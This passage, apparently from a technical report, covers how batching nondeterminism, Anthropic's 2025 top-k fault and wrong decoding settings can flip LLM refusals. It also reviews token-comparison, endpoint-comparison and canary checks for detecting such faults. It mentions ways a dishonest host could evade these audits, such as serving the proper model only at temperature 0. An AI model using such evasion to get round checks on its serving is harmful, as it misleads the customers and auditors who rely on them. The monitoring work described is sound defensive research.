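SecureSD still changes the probabilities of later tokens, so it does not preserve outputs either. A provider that adopts any relaxed variant should treat it like a new truncation rule and run a targeted safety regression test.

### Batching and the order of addition

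Rounding probably explains why some of Larsen's prompts flipped even at temperature 0. Computers round after each arithmetic step, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may split its sums differently for different batch sizes. A model's token scores can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Greedy decoding still picks the same token unless the top two are nearly tied, in which case a tiny change can reverse their order and the rest of the reply continues from a different token. In mixture-of-experts models, other users' requests can also affect which subnetworks process a token.

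*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt gave 80 different outputs. Batch-invariant software, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, reduced that to one, but it took 42 seconds on a task that had taken 26. The software can also fail. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, traces an intermittent failure in one of vLLM's own tests to a loss of batch invariance on certain graphics processors.

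These differences matter for safety only if they change refusals. For *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three small models at batch sizes from 1 to 32, always with greedy decoding. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of cases and capability labels, such as whether an answer was correct, in 0.14%, so refusals seemed unusually fragile.

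Follow-up work withdrew much of that claim. Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real. Most of the others were reworded refusals that the automatic scorer had misread. Correcting for these errors reduced the safety rate to about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected rate for capability. Only one person did the reading, so the corrected figure is approximate.

A larger test of 15 models found that safety labels did not, in general, change more often than capability labels (the ratio between the two rates was 0.94). About twice as many safety changes went from compliance to refusal as the other way (159 against 81). The rate of safety changes ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. A model's type of safety training did not predict this rate, but how often its wording changed under batching did, with a correlation of 0.91. A provider could therefore use harmless prompts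 to identify which of its models need closer checking.

Kadadekar also tested whether the other requests in a batch affect the results and found no overall effect. However, the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 points or more, and Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had run together for only 22.1% of the samples. Of the 31 labels that changed, 28 changed in the unsafe direction, which justifies a larger experiment.

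The finding that batching can change refusals held up, and so did the explanation. When Kadadekar reran 55 of the suspect prompts, 22 labels changed under standard vLLM and none did under batch-invariant vLLM. The paper recommends testing refusals at the batch size and with the software that the service uses. A provider that wants an exact equivalence check can also use batch-invariant software temporarily to remove variation from batching during the test, even if it is too slow for daily use.

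### Anthropic's top-k fault

In August and September 2025, a fault in Anthropic's serving software sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. The company's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), traces the fault's origins to December 2024, when engineers added a workaround after noticing that the software occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature 0.

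They identified a mismatch in precision as the cause. Claude computes its token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the processors involved, Google's TPUs, work natively in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler (which translates the code for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits and left others alone. Two operations could then give different results for which token was most likely, and that token could be dropped.

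In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. That exposed a second fault, in the approximate version of top-k that the software used to find the most likely tokens quickly. The approximation was supposed to make mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, but a compiler error sometimes made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

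Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Engineers reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution. The fault did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms.

Two unrelated faults overlapped with this one. A routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, affecting up to 16% of the model's requests in the worst hour. A misconfiguration made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. Each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict each other.

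Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations did not reveal the problem. The company explains, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes", so an average score barely moved. The top-k fault could also make the same prompt work in one request and fail in the next, and turning on debugging tools could make the fault disappear. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, and the company had no good way to match complaints with recent changes to its systems.

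Anthropic replaced the approximate top-k with an exact one and moved more of the calculation to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of speed. It also developed more sensitive evaluations and began running them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who objected that the company was relying on evaluations where it should have had unit tests, which check small pieces of code directly. The criticism is fair for this fault, because a test comparing the approximate top-k with an exact one over many batch sizes would have been much more likely to catch it than a benchmark of finished answers. The repair did not preserve outputs perfectly either. McAllister warns that results may differ slightly near the top-p threshold and that some users may want to adjust their top-p value.

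Anthropic and its users reported only harm to quality, and nobody has documented a safety failure. Anthropic's incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), likewise describes only degraded responses. But a fault of this kind could affect safety. If the software dropped the most likely token on the plain burglary request, it would remove the refusal and raise the chance of compliance from 2% to 100%.

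### Comparing tokens with a reference

The most direct equivalence check replays a service's replies through a trusted copy of the model. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe a version that works at any temperature if both sides know the random seed. Many servers sample by adding random noise to each token's score, multiplied by the temperature, and taking the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so the reference copy can calculate which token it would have chosen at every position. If ℓ is a token's score and g its noise, the check measures

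δ = (ℓ + T·g for the reference's choice) − (ℓ + T·g for the service's choice)

The gap is zero when the two choices match, which they did more than 98% of the time in the main experiments. Rounding causes small gaps, while a wrong setting causes larger or more frequent ones. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with known good runs.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three open models with deliberate faults. The check detected weights compressed to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler faults, such as a compressed cache, generally took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. The check also detected a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 within a few thousand tokens, except in one model when the service and the reference ran on different hardware. It worked there too once the hardware matched. At a few dollars per million tokens, a check of 5,000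 tokens costs a cent or two.

How a tester combines the gaps affects which faults the check can find. In another trial, the software ignored the model's scores for 1% of tokens and picked at random from the top few. A simple average did not detect one form of this fault, but a measure that gave more weight to rare, large gaps did. Anthropic's fault was also intermittent, so a provider should monitor both measures.

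Exact speculative decoding preserves the model's output probabilities but uses random numbers in a different order, so at T = 0.7 the same seed can produce different text even when the implementation is correct. A provider can compare tokens at temperature 0, where the text should match apart from rounding effects, and use a statistical test to compare output distributions at the temperature it serves.

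Customers can run the temperature-0 check themselves on an open-weight model, since it needs no seed. But it won't detect a wrong temperature or truncation value, and a dishonest host could pass it by running the proper model only for temperature-0 requests. Customers of closed models can't run the check because they don't have the weights.

### Comparing two endpoints

A customer who can see only text can test whether two endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) sample from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect replies to the same prompts from both. For every pair of replies to a prompt, they count the positions where the two have the same token or character. The test statistic is

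average matches within A + average matches within B − 2 × average matches between A and B

If replies match at an average of 20 positions within A, 22 within B and 16 between A and B, the result is 10. It would be close to zero for identical endpoints. To judge whether 10 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ by at least that much.

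With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed weights and watermarks. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that were serving Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and the samples suggested that its replies varied less than they should have. A lower temperature or stricter truncation could cause this, though other changes could too. Some endpoints were as far from the reference as an entirely different model would have been. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.)

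Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Moonshot AI in which tool calls from some hosts of its Kimi K2 model were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference. A safety result from one host is therefore weak evidence about another host that advertises the same model.

The power of such tests depends heavily on the models and prompts. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), the same kind of test usually had a detection rate of about 5% for compressed versions of smaller models, no better than chance. A host could also escape detection by sending only a fifth of requests to a cheaper model. Differences between serving programs sometimes caused false alarms. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one reply from the API for each prompt, which it compares with many from a local copy. If the two models match, the API's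 reply is equally likely to take any rank among the local replies. The test needs a trusted copy of the model, and Karvonen and colleagues note that it did not reliably detect 8-bit compression.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. At 77% power, the test would miss nearly one real change in four, so "no difference found" has the same weakness here as in a refusal test. A failure shows only that the text has changed, which could mean a harmless change of wording or a serious loss of refusals.

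### Canary prompts

Tests before a change can't catch a fault that appears later or only under heavy load. To catch such faults, a provider or customer can use a program that sends a fixed set of requests, called canary prompts, on a schedule and compares the results with earlier ones.

Checking that a change has left outputs unaltered can be very cheap. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token and record the log-probabilities that some APIs return with it. The averages over repeated requests were sensitive enough to reveal one step of fine-tuning, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. For APIs that return only text, *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies a model from the distribution of its one-token answers to requests for a random choice, which differs between models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*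 (2026) also uses the first token and includes tests on live APIs.

These methods mainly target changes to the model. To monitor decoding settings, a provider can choose harmless prompts whose answers depend on them:

- **Truncation.** A harmless prompt with the same 98% to 2% split as the burglary request never draws the rarer token at a top-p of 0.95. If a fault switches truncation off, 149 draws have a 95% chance of revealing it.
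- **Temperature.** Suppose that the model chooses between two words and picks the rarer one 30% of the time at T = 1. At T = 0.7 it would do so about 23% of the time. Around 300 one-word replies would detect a change from 0.7 to 1.0 with 80% power.
- **A missing top token.** If the likeliest token is almost certain, any other answer is suspicious. A fault that affects one request in 100 would take 299 draws to catch with 95% probability.

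Intermittent faults may depend on batch size, so the canaries should run on the live service, at busy and quiet times and on every type of hardware. One-token canaries can't reveal a new selector or a repetition penalty that acts later in a reply, so the set should include some full-length answers. An hourly check with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about seven false alarms a month, so the provider should use a stricter threshold or repeat a failed check before alerting anyone.

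| Check | What it needs | Reported or expected detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token comparison (Karvonen and colleagues) | Model weights, and the seed above temperature 0 | Four-bit weights within 300 tokens; subtler faults generally within 5,000 | A cent or two |
| Endpoint comparison (Gao and colleagues) | About 250 text replies from each side | Median power of 77.4%, but much lower in some later tests | Under $1 |
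| Log-probability canaries (Chauvin and colleagues) | An API that returns log-probabilities | One step of fine-tuning | One output token per request |
| Canaries for decoding settings | Prompts with known answer frequencies | The examples above, with 149 to 300 draws | A few hundred output tokens |

When one of these checks fails, the provider should restore the previous software if it can and run the targeted safety test before trying the change again. It should also record the time of every serving change in the same system as the canary results. In August 2025, a routine load-balancing change sent more Claude requests to the wrong servers. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic's engineers did not immediately connect them to the change.
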